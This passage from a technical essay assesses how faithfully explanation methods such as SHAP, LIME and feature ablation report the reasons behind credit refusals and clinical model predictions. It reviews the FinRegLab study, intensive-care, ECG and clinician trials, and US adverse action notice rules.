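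Other lenders may explain a complicated model through a simpler stand-in. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) found that a neural credit model and a logistic regression built to imitate it gave different reason codes. The paper is built around a commercial product that supplies its own reason codes, so this finding serves a commercial interest. Even so, a tester should ablate the model that made the decision, because a stand-in's reasons could pass every test run on the stand-in and still not hold for that model.

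### "Drop one" and "impute median"

An opinion piece in American Banker says that most lenders find their reasons in one of two ways. With "drop one", the lender removes a variable from the model and measures how much the score changes. With "impute median", it replaces the variable with its median across the dataset. In both cases, the lender repeats this for each variable and reports those with the largest effects.

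Both methods are single-feature ablations. Impute-median is the removal score *aᵢ* from earlier, with the median as the replacement value. Drop-one is less clearly defined, because most models can't run with a variable missing. Leaving the variable blank may itself give the model information, and refitting without it produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

The article promotes the Shapley-based approach of Zest AI, which sells credit models and explanation software. Zest AI's *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) calls Shapley's mathematics "the only defensible way" to explain such models. The claim about what most lenders do therefore needs independent support, and Blattner and colleagues provide little. They describe lenders comparing a refused applicant with an approved one, or with a group of approved borrowers, but give no figures for how common any method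 is.

The article's criticism that these methods mishandle interactions has better support. Nair, Feng and colleagues work at Wells Fargo, a bank that has to produce adverse action notices itself. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), they find that explaining a decision is straightforward for an additive model but not for one with interactions, even if the model is otherwise linear.

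On the scorecard, where the median and mean are the same, impute-median gives the right answer of 1.8, 0.8 and 1.0. But it fails on another invented model, which adds 3 to the log-odds if an applicant has either a recent missed payment or utilisation above 90%, and 0.5 for many enquiries. One applicant has all three, and the median applicant has none. As with the sepsis alarm, replacing only her missed payment or only her utilisation changes nothing, while replacing her enquiries lowers the log-odds by 0.5. Impute-median would therefore give enquiries as the main reason and leave out the missed payment and utilisation, which together added 3. Shapley values give 1.5 to each of those two and 0.5 to enquiries.

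The article also objects that both methods score hypothetical applicants who would never exist. The complaint is fair, but it is not a reason to prefer interventional Shapley values, which also mix one person's data with another's and do so for many more combinations.

### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

The most thorough public test of credit explanations dates from 2022 and was updated in July 2023. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, ran it with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures funded it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that machine-learning models were by then deciding applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week.

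The researchers used credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. There were about 650,000 applicants, split almost equally between training and testing. They built four models to predict serious card delinquency or bankruptcy within two years:

- a logistic regression and a small neural network, each using 44 features
- an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, each using all 652 features

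The two complex models predicted default better than the two simple ones. Their AUCs were 0.871 and 0.860, compared with 0.820 and 0.802 for the simple models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

Seven companies took part in the wider project: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five of them supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The published results don't identify the companies. For each of 3,000 refused applicants, all given a default risk above 10% by the XGBoost model, each tool had to list four features behind the refusal.

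Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers compared the tools with one another and with features picked at random. They ran two tests:

- **Nearest neighbours.** Find other applicants who closely match the refused one on the four named features, and see whether the model accepts them. If it often does, something else must have mattered.
- **Perturbation.** Change the four features and see how far the predicted risk falls. Numerical features moved by one standard deviation in the applicant's favour, within the range seen in the data. Yes-or-no features flipped, and categories changed at random.

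The perturbation test resembles ablation, but it doesn't set features to their means. It also relies on each tool to indicate which direction is favourable, so a tool that identifies the right feature but the wrong direction will score badly.

| Source of the four features | Neighbours accepted, complex models | Accepted after changes, complex models | Neighbours accepted, logistic regression | Accepted after changes, logistic regression |
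|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, the four tools that picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values did best on both tests. LIME was barely better than chance. Its features beat random ones in 56% of the perturbation comparisons, and changing them raised the predicted risk by one percentage point on average.

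Two other tools also used SHAP but ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, so a feature that helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusing her. For one of these tools, the complex models accepted 24% of the neighbours. That tool's SHAP values may have been good, and the error may have been only in how it ranked them.

The two tests gave different results for the logistic regression. SHAP did better on the neighbours test, but LIME did better on the perturbation test, lowering the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for SHAP. This may be because the perturbation test changes features by one standard deviation, which favours features with large weights, as it did when the gradient ranking beat the Shapley ranking on the scorecard.

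Four companies also supplied their own credit models. In five of these models, changing the four named features reversed between 11% and 38% of the refusals.

### What correlated features did to the results

The complex models refused 96% of the people who resembled an applicant on the four features the best tools named, yet improving those features reversed the refusal for only 13% of applicants. Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the difference to correlation between features. Someone who matches an applicant on recent missed card payments probably also resembles her on older missed payments, balances and utilisation. The neighbour test therefore compares people who are alike in many ways, while the perturbation test changes four fields and leaves hundreds of related ones unchanged.

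The neighbour test can't show whether the model uses a feature. If two fields were always identical and the model read only one, a tool that named the other would find the same neighbours and get the same score as a tool that named the right one. The perturbation test would catch the mistake, because changing an unused field doesn't change the model's output. To check for this, the researchers also perturbed the feature most closely correlated with each named one. For the complex models, perturbing the features named by the four best tools always lowered the predicted risk more than perturbing the correlated features did. For the features LIME named, this was true only 56% of the time.

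Even the best tools often disagreed about an individual applicant. When two of the four best tools each named four features for the same applicant, they shared an average of 1.8 on the complex models and 2.4 on the logistic regression. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of 0.3 features on the complex models.

The report says that much of the disagreement among good tools disappears when related features count as matches, but its figures support this less clearly. Grouping features by what they describe, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised the overlap only from 1.8 to 2.25. Grouping them by loan type raised it to 3.1, but there were only four types, so many matches would happen by chance. On that measure, pairs drawn from all nine tools agreed more often, on average, than pairs drawn from the four best.

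The study's age and design limit what a lender can conclude from it now. The data end in 2017, and the models went through less development than a lender's would. The bureau also required the researchers to mask some feature names, so nobody could test the mapping from features to reason codes. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that some banks have since begun adapting their compliance practices to such models, but no later public study appears to have repeated the comparison of commercial tools on bureau data.

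### What researchers have measured since

Newer studies use public datasets and open-source methods. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026), of the consumer credit company Credit Karma, compared five attribution methods. One was the paper's own, which multiplies each feature's distance from the mean by a noise-filtered gradient.

The comparison began with three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 records and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. Because Katakam wrote the formulas that generated the data, the "true" attributions could be calculated for every record. The study then turned to two real datasets, one on 30,000 credit card customers and the other on whether people have a high income. There it used ROAR, with training means as the replacement values. The methods ranked as follows, with 1 the best:

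| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Card default | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| LIME | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Input times gradient | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The ranking of the explanation methods changed almost completely between datasets. LIME came last on two artificial tasks and first on card default, while the two best methods on income were the two worst on card default. Differences on the real data were tiny. On card default, for example, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) ranged from 0.374 to 0.383.

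The results can't support Katakam's conclusion that all five methods found comparably important features in the real data. The comparison included no random ranking, and five uninformative rankings would also have scored about the same as each other. The card-default network also had little accuracy to lose. It was right 77.4% of the time, while predicting that nobody would default is right about 78% of the time, because about 22% of customers in that dataset defaulted.

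The artificial tasks have a different problem because their known answers describe the formula behind the data, not the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network fitted its training data perfectly even though the labels contained random errors, so it had probably learned to use some irrelevant features. A faithful attribution would give those features some weight and score lower than a method that filters out noise. Katakam also defined the true attributions on these tasks as a gradient times the feature's value, which is close to how AGOP-IxG works, so SHAP could score lower even if it correctly computed what it is designed to measure.

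*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tests LIME, Kernel SHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. Its feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean, so it is the same as impute-median except that it uses the mean instead of the median.

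One of their tests changes features and checks whether the output changes in proportion to the attributions. The published table reverses the sign so that lower is better; with the usual sign, a perfect score is 1. On cases that all three models got right, average scores with the usual sign ranged across ten bands of model performance from 0.81 to 0.94 for feature ablation, 0.28 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME.

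Feature ablation's lead is little evidence of its quality, because the test works in much the same way as the method, as Pereira and colleagues themselves point out. A lender that chose its reasons by impute-median and then checked them one at a time against the median would get an excellent score, even for the applicant whose notice omitted the missed payment.

In the deletion test, the large differences between methods vanished. Feature ablation still came first in nine of the ten performance bands, but never by more than 0.011. LIME beat Kernel SHAP in eight bands, although Kernel SHAP had beaten LIME in all ten on the other test. Both methods may have done worse because of their settings. Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples per case, on datasets that averaged 93 features, one of which had 1,776. LIME used a very narrow neighbourhood around each case. The results are reported by performance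 band, not by dataset, so a lender can't tell how the methods did on credit data.

### Removing the loan amount from German Credit

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by removing the most important feature, the loan amount, from a boosted-tree model trained on the German Credit dataset and retraining the model. An explanation based on the model should then change, while one based on general knowledge about lending would probably still mention the loan amount.

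The explanations were written answers to 12 questions, not rankings. A language model inferred from each answer how edits to the applicant's record would change the risk, for instance that a longer loan would raise it. The score is roughly the share of edits that moved the credit model's output in the implied direction, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Source of the explanation | Original model | Without loan amount |
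|---|---|---|
| Language model with no access to the credit model | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Dashboard of standard explanation tools | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| FAX, which tests its claims on the credit model | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| TalkToModel, an earlier question-answering system | 0.62 | 0.60 |

A language model that had never queried the original model scored highest on it. Credit models mostly match common sense about what makes a loan risky, so a plausible guess will often be right. Even after the loan amount was removed, the language model tied with FAX, the method that Kim and colleagues propose.

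The results differed on the other two datasets. Kim and colleagues removed blood glucose from a diabetes model and the number of prior crimes from a model of reoffending. In the full table, the guesser's score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on diabetes and fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on reoffending, though the paper's text gives the last figure as 0.54. After the removal, a different method scored best on each dataset. These scores are too weak to rank the methods, because there were so few questions and retraining may have changed the models in ways other than removing the feature. They do show that a lender can't treat a high score as evidence of faithfulness until it knows what a well-informed guesser would score.

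### What an average score says about one notice

After reading these studies, a lender might reasonably choose SHAP and confirm on its own refused applicants that SHAP's ranking beats a random one. That wouldn't show that a particular applicant's notice is right.

Suppose the lender refuses 100 people with the same scorecard values as our applicant, and measures comprehensiveness relative to the average applicant. The correct reasons, utilisation and enquiries, score 0.601. If the software wrongly gives ten of these people debt-to-income as the second reason, the average falls to 0.597, too small a difference to notice. If it gives all 100 the wrong second reason, the average is 0.563, still above the 0.515 that randomly chosen pairs would score. Any notice that names utilisation scores well because utilisation is so important.

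*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the rule for credit scoring systems, under which an individual notice may not leave out any factor that was "a principal reason for adverse action". Beating random features on average is a much lower standard. The four best tools in the FinRegLab study all met this lower standard on the complex models, but any two of them still disagreed on more than half of the features they named for a typical applicant.

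The lender can test each notice by checking whether replacing a stated reason with another field improves it. For our applicant, replacing debt-to-income with enquiries raises comprehensiveness, which reveals the error. With 30 fields and two stated reasons, the lender can try 28 other fields in place of the second reason, using one run of the model for each. The lender could then report the share of notices that a swap would improve, and by how much. If the margin is narrow, a different comparison group could reverse the order.

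This check tests individual fields, but the applicant reads phrases that describe them. If the lender merges several fields into one reason, it should ablate them together and compare the result with the results for other merged groups. Even then, the test doesn't show whether the phrase describes the fields accurately.

### Faithful reasons and useful advice

Adverse action notices are also meant to educate. Collazo (2021), in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, quotes the law's legislative history, which expresses the hope that rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". An applicant who learns this may still not know what to change.

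Enquiries are a faithful second reason for our applicant, but they give her little to act on. The notice omits that, with the lender's cut-off at 0.5, she would be refused even with an average number of enquiries. It also omits that she could be accepted by lowering her utilisation alone, from 1.5 standard deviations above the mean to less than 0.17.

Blattner and colleagues asked companies for changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year. On the logistic regression, the suggestions averaged eight changes and worked for 80% of applicants. On XGBoost they averaged 62 changes and worked for 36%, and on the larger neural network they averaged 137 and worked for 27%. One tool worked for 98% of applicants on XGBoost, but it needed 235 changes per person. Between a quarter and a half of the changes suggested for XGBoost and the larger neural network were larger than any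 the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

For the two complex models, the features a company suggested changing typically included only one of the four reasons it had given for refusing the same applicant, and for over a third of applicants they included none. An applicant cannot change some faithful reasons, such as a short credit history, in the short term.

Following the advice can also change other parts of the record. Blattner and colleagues give the example of someone who pays down her credit cards with a personal loan. Her card balances fall but her loan balances rise, so her score may improve much less than a test that changed only the card balances would predict.

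## Evidence from clinical models

Finding a replacement value that removes a reading and does nothing else is harder for a hospital chart than for a credit file. An infection can change most of the chart, while paying off a card with a loan changes two or three fields in the credit file. Hospital staff also decide from hour to hour which parts of the chart to fill in. Recent clinical studies have used different replacement values, and the choice often determined which explanation method ranked best.

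### Missing tests and impossible patients

Vital signs and laboratory results move together, so replacing one of them can create a patient who couldn't exist, like the earlier patient in shock with a normal blood pressure and a racing pulse. A similar problem arises with readings taken over time. Suppose one patient's lactate falls from 6 to 4 to 2 over a day, while another's rises from 2 to 4 to 6. The average course is 4, 4, 4, which describes neither patient. If the tester replaces only the recovering patient's last reading with the average, his lactate becomes 6, 4, 4. The tester meant to remove information, but the change makes his recovery seem to have stalled, and a model that uses trends may raise its estimate of his risk.

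Gaps in the record also cause problems because they carry information, like the earlier blank lactate field that suggested a healthier patient. Statisticians call this informative missingness. Records of care can be informative in the same way. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model trained on intensive-care records for which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. People tend to call a priest when they already expect a death, so the visit predicts the death without causing it.

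Suppose a sepsis model adds 0.7 to the log-odds when a doctor has ordered a lactate test, plus 0.5 for each unit by which the result exceeds the ward average of 2. For a patient with a lactate of 5, it adds 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2. Replacing his result with the average lowers the log-odds by 1.5, while deleting the test lowers them by 2.2. The difference of 0.7 comes from the order alone, which is of little use to the doctor who placed it because it only reflects her own suspicion. An alert that lists "lactate" as its reason combines the two parts, but a tester can separate them by running both ablations.

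### The replacement value and the winner in intensive care

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of ablation on MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records. They used 48-hour records from two versions of the database, with 28,626 and 46,140 episodes and more than 130 variables. They trained five kinds of network to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week.

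Their own explanation method, TI-SAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations. Each feature, or "concept", covers a few variables over certain stretches of time. For example, one concept responds to rising creatinine with falling urine output, a sign of kidney injury. A second small network then selects the concepts behind each prediction.

For one network that predicts death, comprehensiveness was 0.149 for TI-SAE, 0.100 for the network's attention weights, 0.086 for integrated gradients and 0.009 for TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences. Readings chosen at random scored 0.001.

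The replacement value in this test was the patient's own nearest reading of the same variable. This keeps the record realistic, but the test can miss the effect of a steady abnormality. If a patient's lactate stays between 7.8 and 8.1 all day, swapping one reading for its neighbour changes almost nothing, even if lactate is the main reason for the prediction. Yeo and colleagues also ran the test with the training median as the replacement, and again with the reading deleted. The table gives the method with the best average score for each network across the three tasks and both datasets, with TI-SAE's score in brackets where another method scored better. TSR is a gradient method adapted to time series, and DynaMask learns which readings to hide.

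| Network | Nearest reading | Median | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | TI-SAE 0.086 | Integrated gradients 0.100 (0.092) | TI-SAE 0.197 |
| Transformer with pretraining | TI-SAE 0.076 | Integrated gradients 0.086 (0.071) | TI-SAE 0.071 |
| HyMaTE | TI-SAE 0.097 | TI-SAE 0.099 | Attention 0.143 (0.118) |
| BAT | TI-SAE 0.043 | TSR 0.071 (0.038) | TSR 0.100 (0.074) |
| STraTS | TSR 0.071 (0.016) | Integrated gradients 0.106 (0.015) | DynaMask 0.252 (0.067) |

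TI-SAE won seven of the 15 comparisons, two of them by margins too small to matter (0.001 and 0.002). On STraTS with median replacement, it did worse than random readings, which scored 0.025. Yeo and colleagues attribute its weakness there to the network's design, which doesn't keep the variables separate enough for their method. The results also depended on the task. When the first kind of network predicted long stays instead of deaths in the older records, integrated gradients scored 0.050 and TI-SAE scored 0.041.

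There are two reasons to discount TI-SAE's wins. First, Yeo and colleagues trained its selector with one penalty for choosing concepts that failed to reproduce the network's output on their own, and another for choosing concepts whose removal failed to lower the output by a set margin. These penalties rewarded versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the properties the test measured, although training removed concepts and the test removed readings. The rival gradient methods had no such training. Second, the comparison ranked readings for integrated gradients by absolute size, as two of the SHAP tools in the FinRegLab study did, so readings that counted against the prediction could rank near the top.

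Integrated gradients had an advantage of their own in the median column, because the method and the test both used median values. Yeo and colleagues had tried two reference inputs for the method and kept the median because it scored better. Hameed and colleagues at Capital One set out to avoid this kind of overlap.

Attention weights did far better under deletion than under the nearest-reading test, at 0.191 against 0.053 for the first network. Deleting random readings lowered the output by only 0.006, so the gap isn't simply due to deletion being more destructive. The readings with high attention weights may be ones whose existence matters more than their value, which is what informative missingness would produce. In discussing reference inputs, Yeo and colleagues similarly say that comparing a reading with nothing measures the importance of its having been taken, while comparing it with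 the median measures the importance of its value.

The methods ranked differently again on sufficiency. On the mortality network from the start of this comparison, keeping a random tenth of the readings and replacing the rest with their neighbours moved the prediction by 0.056. Keeping the top tenth according to integrated gradients moved it by 0.164, nearly three times as much. TimeSHAP, which had barely beaten random readings on comprehensiveness, came second at 0.029, behind TI-SAE. A hospital that read only one of the two scores could reasonably choose or reject either integrated gradients or TimeSHAP, depending on which score it read.

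Yeo and colleagues also ablated the concepts themselves, which is closer to a component test than what most clinical studies do. They set the selected concepts to zero, starting with the most important. Removing the top 26 moved the predicted risk by 0.170, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 in random order. The random order drew only on the 64 concepts the selector had chosen, so this control is stricter than a random draw from the whole dictionary. They call this zero ablation, but it resembles mean ablation. The autoencoder works on differences from each variable's average representation, so removing every concept leaves that average plus a learned constant.

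### Borrowing values from real patients

Resample ablation uses no averages. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) applied it to a model from the European PRE-ACT project that predicts whether a woman will develop arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The model has 207 rules over 79 attributes, and each rule that fits a patient adds to the score for or against swelling.

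For each of 3,670 patients, the study replaced up to ten top-ranked attributes, one after another, with a reference patient's values. It repeated this with ten reference patients and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. It also replaced each attribute alone and checked how well the attributions matched those separate effects.

| Ranking | Average fall | Steps at which the predicted class changed | Correlation with single-attribute effects |
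|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.378 | 35.0% | 0.336 |
| Count of matching rules | 0.299 | 27.8% | 0.169 |
| Weighted count | 0.259 | 24.4% | 0.153 |
| LIME | 0.225 | 20.7% | 0.251 |
| Random | 0.039 | 3.9% | – |

Umbrico and colleagues propose the weighted count, but they report that it performed worse than a plain count of how often each attribute appears in the rules that fit the patient. This result makes their comparison easier to trust than one in which the proposed method performs best.

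LIME ranks last among the four methods on the deletion curve but second on single-attribute effects. Overlapping rules probably explain part of this difference, because when one rule is disabled another can still produce the same result, as with the two signs in the sepsis alarm. A method can therefore describe the separate effects fairly well and still choose a poor set of attributes to remove together.

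SHAP's ranking of attributes varied with the reference group. The researchers computed SHAP values against five different groups of 30 patients, and two runs shared about six of their top ten attributes for a typical patient. SHAP's leading score of 0.378 in the deletion test came from the average of the five runs. A clinic that ran SHAP once, with one group of 30, would show its patients a noisier ranking than that average.

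Each borrowed value is realistic on its own, but Umbrico and colleagues warn that mixing attributes from different women can produce an implausible profile. The model has a separate column for each category, including "unknown", so a replacement can produce a woman who both has diabetes and has unknown diabetes status. Two of these "unknown" columns, for diabetes and for a type of radiotherapy, appeared among LIME's top five attributes in more than 99% of cases. The developers filled in missing numerical values with medians. For a woman whose tumour size was missing, median ablation of tumour size would therefore change nothing, and a tester couldn't tell her apart from a woman whose tumour was the median size.

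### When a few words score higher than the whole note

With free text, a tester again has to choose how to replace what is removed, because a word can be deleted or swapped for a placeholder. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, used both methods to audit language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing a reply. The clinical part used 300 invented emergency-department notes. Each contained one or two sentences with real danger signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, and two neutral sentences. A third of the notes also had an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family.

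On the question of whether the patient needed immediate care, the words that LIME ranked highest had a sufficiency of −0.096, compared with −0.108 for ordinary SHAP and −0.124 for a version of SHAP that works in log-odds. The negative scores mean that the selected words alone gave a higher probability than the whole note.

Delaunay concludes that the neutral and distracting sentences had been diluting the model's certainty. This reading is reasonable and matches the circuits with recovery above 1, which left out the parts that pushed the output in the opposite direction. But deleting most of a note also leaves a string of fragments, and the model may be responding to those. When Delaunay put a placeholder where each missing word had been, the three scores shrank to −0.009, 0.004 and −0.028. This test is no better, because the models had never seen the placeholder in pretraining. Since the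 scores depend so heavily on the replacement, it is impossible to tell how much of the −0.124 is due to dilution.

By convention lower sufficiency is better, and the paper marks −0.124 as the best result. For a doctor, the ideal is zero, because a negative score means the highlighted words alone make the model look more certain than it was. That extra certainty may also be in a wrong answer, since the test measures confidence in whichever answer the model gave. These scores come from the smallest model in the audit, which got only 63% of the triage questions right and often erred by rating urgent patients as needing immediate care. Larger models got at least 97% right on the three-way triage question, but the sufficiency scores don't cover them.

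Delaunay knew which sentences in the notes held the danger signs, so the explanations could also be checked for plausibility. Removing one word at a time did best, with about 55% of its top words in those sentences, compared with 48% for SHAP. Yet on the same question it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods, at 0.382, while the others ranged from 0.422 to 0.455. Yeo and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. On the pretrained transformer, the method whose attributions agreed best with a standard score of organ failure had a comprehensiveness of 0.030, less than half of TI-SAE's 0.076.

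### Guidelines or perturbation for heart traces

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are hard to ablate convincingly because the trace is continuous, and replacing a stretch of it with an average can leave an abrupt jump that no heart would produce. Two studies from 2026 took opposite approaches to this problem.

Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, compared 13 gradient-based explanation methods with clinical guidelines. For each of four heart conditions, cardiologists helped mark the part of the heartbeat that doctors should inspect under the guidelines, and the researchers measured how much of each method's attribution fell there. They ran no ablation test, and they left out explanation methods that perturb the signal because off-distribution inputs cause distortions.

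For reduced blood supply to the heart muscle, the relevant part of the electrocardiogram is the ST segment, a nearly flat stretch after the tall spike called the R peak. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a common method, put 4.6% of its attribution on the ST segment, while a variant that uses only the sign of the signal, not its height, put 63.8% there. Random attribution would have put 38.1% there. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random on at least one condition, and several mostly followed the height of the trace.

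Gumpfer and colleagues argue that one model cannot account for both 4.6% and 63.8%. Their argument is not decisive, because the two variants may measure different things, as gradients and Shapley values did on the scorecard. The model may be more sensitive to each millivolt in the ST segment, while the much taller R peak adds more to the output in total. A method that multiplies by height would then be right to rank the R peak first by total contribution, and one that ignores height would be right to rank the ST segment first by sensitivity.

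Judging explanations by their agreement with guidelines also assumes that the model uses the same features of a trace as a cardiologist would. Gumpfer and colleagues made this more likely by using accurate models and only cases that those models had correctly flagged. But if a model had learned to recognise the noise of one hospital's machine, a faithful explanation would highlight that noise and fail the test. They acknowledge this and say they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. Their design can detect, without distorting any signal, an explanation method that highlights the same peaks whatever the disease.

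In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) trained two identical networks on pictures of single heartbeats to detect a dangerous delay in the heart's recovery between beats. They trained one on plain black traces and the other on traces with the area under the relevant interval coloured on a scale based on a clinical risk chart. They then perturbed the regions of the trace that each explanation marked as important and measured the change in predicted risk.

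The test covered 125 at-risk heartbeats from 17 people with epilepsy. The coloured network's explanations scored much higher for faithfulness than the plain network's. With occlusion, the median scores were 0.82 and −0.63. But the score depended heavily on the risk the network assigned to the beat, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, and the coloured network had flagged 85 of the 125 beats while the plain one had flagged only 23. On the 20 beats that both had classified correctly, the coloured network's advantage disappeared, and for three methods the plain network scored higher.

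Part of this probably comes from the scale, and a log-odds score would have allowed a fairer comparison of the two networks. The scale doesn't explain the negative scores, which mean that the risk rose when the researchers perturbed the important regions. In a beat that the network rates as low-risk, the most influential regions may be the ones that keep the risk low. The perturbation itself may also have made the picture look abnormal, and the paper doesn't state what replaced the perturbed regions.

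Hutchinson and colleagues found the problem themselves and withdrew most of the claim about faithfulness. They kept the claim that colour helps explanations focus on the right interval. That result also has a weakness, because the colour fills much the same area that explanations score well for focusing on.

Perturbation is still the better choice for finding out what the model uses, because checking agreement with guidelines doesn't involve testing the model on altered traces. The ECG results suggest some precautions, such as comparing only beats with similar predicted risk, scoring the change in log-odds, and, as a control, perturbing random stretches of the same length. Testers could replace the ST segment with the average patient's segment, blended at the edges to avoid a step.

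### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

A faithful explanation may not help a doctor notice that the model is wrong. A seizure can temporarily raise lactate without any infection. If a sepsis model sounds an alarm because of that lactate, "high lactate" is both the true reason and a sensible one, so a doctor who doesn't know about the seizure has no cause to question the alarm. Such false alarms can be common. The PRE-ACT model classed 1,044 women as likely to develop arm swelling, but only 259 women in the whole dataset did. At least three-quarters of its positive predictions were therefore false alarms, and SHAP could explain each of them faithfully.

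*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. It recommends comparing how often each contributor appears, and with what values, across correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. If the contributors and their values look the same in each group, the explanations won't help anyone tell correct alarms from false ones.

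Only an experiment with clinicians can settle whether explanations help in practice. In a well-known one published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned US hospital clinicians to see a model's predictions with or without image explanations while diagnosing patients described in vignettes. Some of the models were deliberately biased. Their predictions made clinicians less accurate, and explanations that could have revealed the bias did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

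Wrong AI advice can make radiologists much less accurate. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test explanations, but it indicates how much lost accuracy an explanation would have to restore.

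Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a map of the regions that supposedly drove the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but only the first increase was significant. The 0.8-point increase amounts to one more correct reading for every five surgeons, who had already considered each scan twice before they saw the map.

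Explanations could clearly raise doctors' accuracy while making them worse at catching the model's errors. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept 90% of its correct advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice. They are right in 0.81 + 0.04 = 85% of cases. Now suppose explanations make the model more persuasive, so that doctors accept 94% of the correct advice but reject only 20% of the wrong advice. They are now right in 0.846 + 0.02 = 86.6% of cases, but they catch half as many of the model's errors. A trial therefore has to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

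The few results that do so are mixed. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) studied ten clinicians who used explained predictions of whether patients would need hospital care. The clinicians followed the system 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much even when it was wrong. More experienced clinicians followed it more often, the opposite of what the mammogram study would suggest, though ten people are too few to establish a trend. The cases the model got wrong also seem to have been harder for the clinicians, which would have made them more likely to defer to it.

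*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately varied whether a system's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones than clinicians who saw none. But the review also lists this experiment as one of three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. This suggests that explanations can help, but hospitals can't yet assume that they will.

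Clinicians' opinions of explanations are even weaker evidence. The imaging review describes a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM highly for understandability and trust, but its median faithfulness in Hutchinson and colleagues' ECG test was 0.003. The settings differ, so the clinicians may have seen more faithful explanations, but ratings of understandability and trust don't measure faithfulness. Umbrico and colleagues asked 29 people to compare three displays of the PRE-ACT model's reasons. Participants preferred a chart or a list of factors to the raw rules, although the chart and the list both used the weighted count, which had done worse than the plain count in the deletion test. Nobody measured whether the preferred displays led to better decisions.

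*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more direct check. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the pairings of features and contributions without telling the doctors, so the model's suggested insulin dose came with a nonsensical explanation. A hospital could do the same in a simulation, with both correct and incorrect suggestions. If doctors make the same decisions with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they aren't using what the explanations contain, and a more faithful explanation wouldn't change what happens to the patient.

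## What regulators and clinicians need from a test report

US lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, but no federal rule specifies how to check their accuracy. European lenders and hospitals are in a similar position. A test report therefore has to contain enough information for readers to judge an explanation themselves.

### What US credit law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires adverse action notices, and Regulation B supplies the details. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation of the regulation, a notice must give the principal reasons for the adverse action, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

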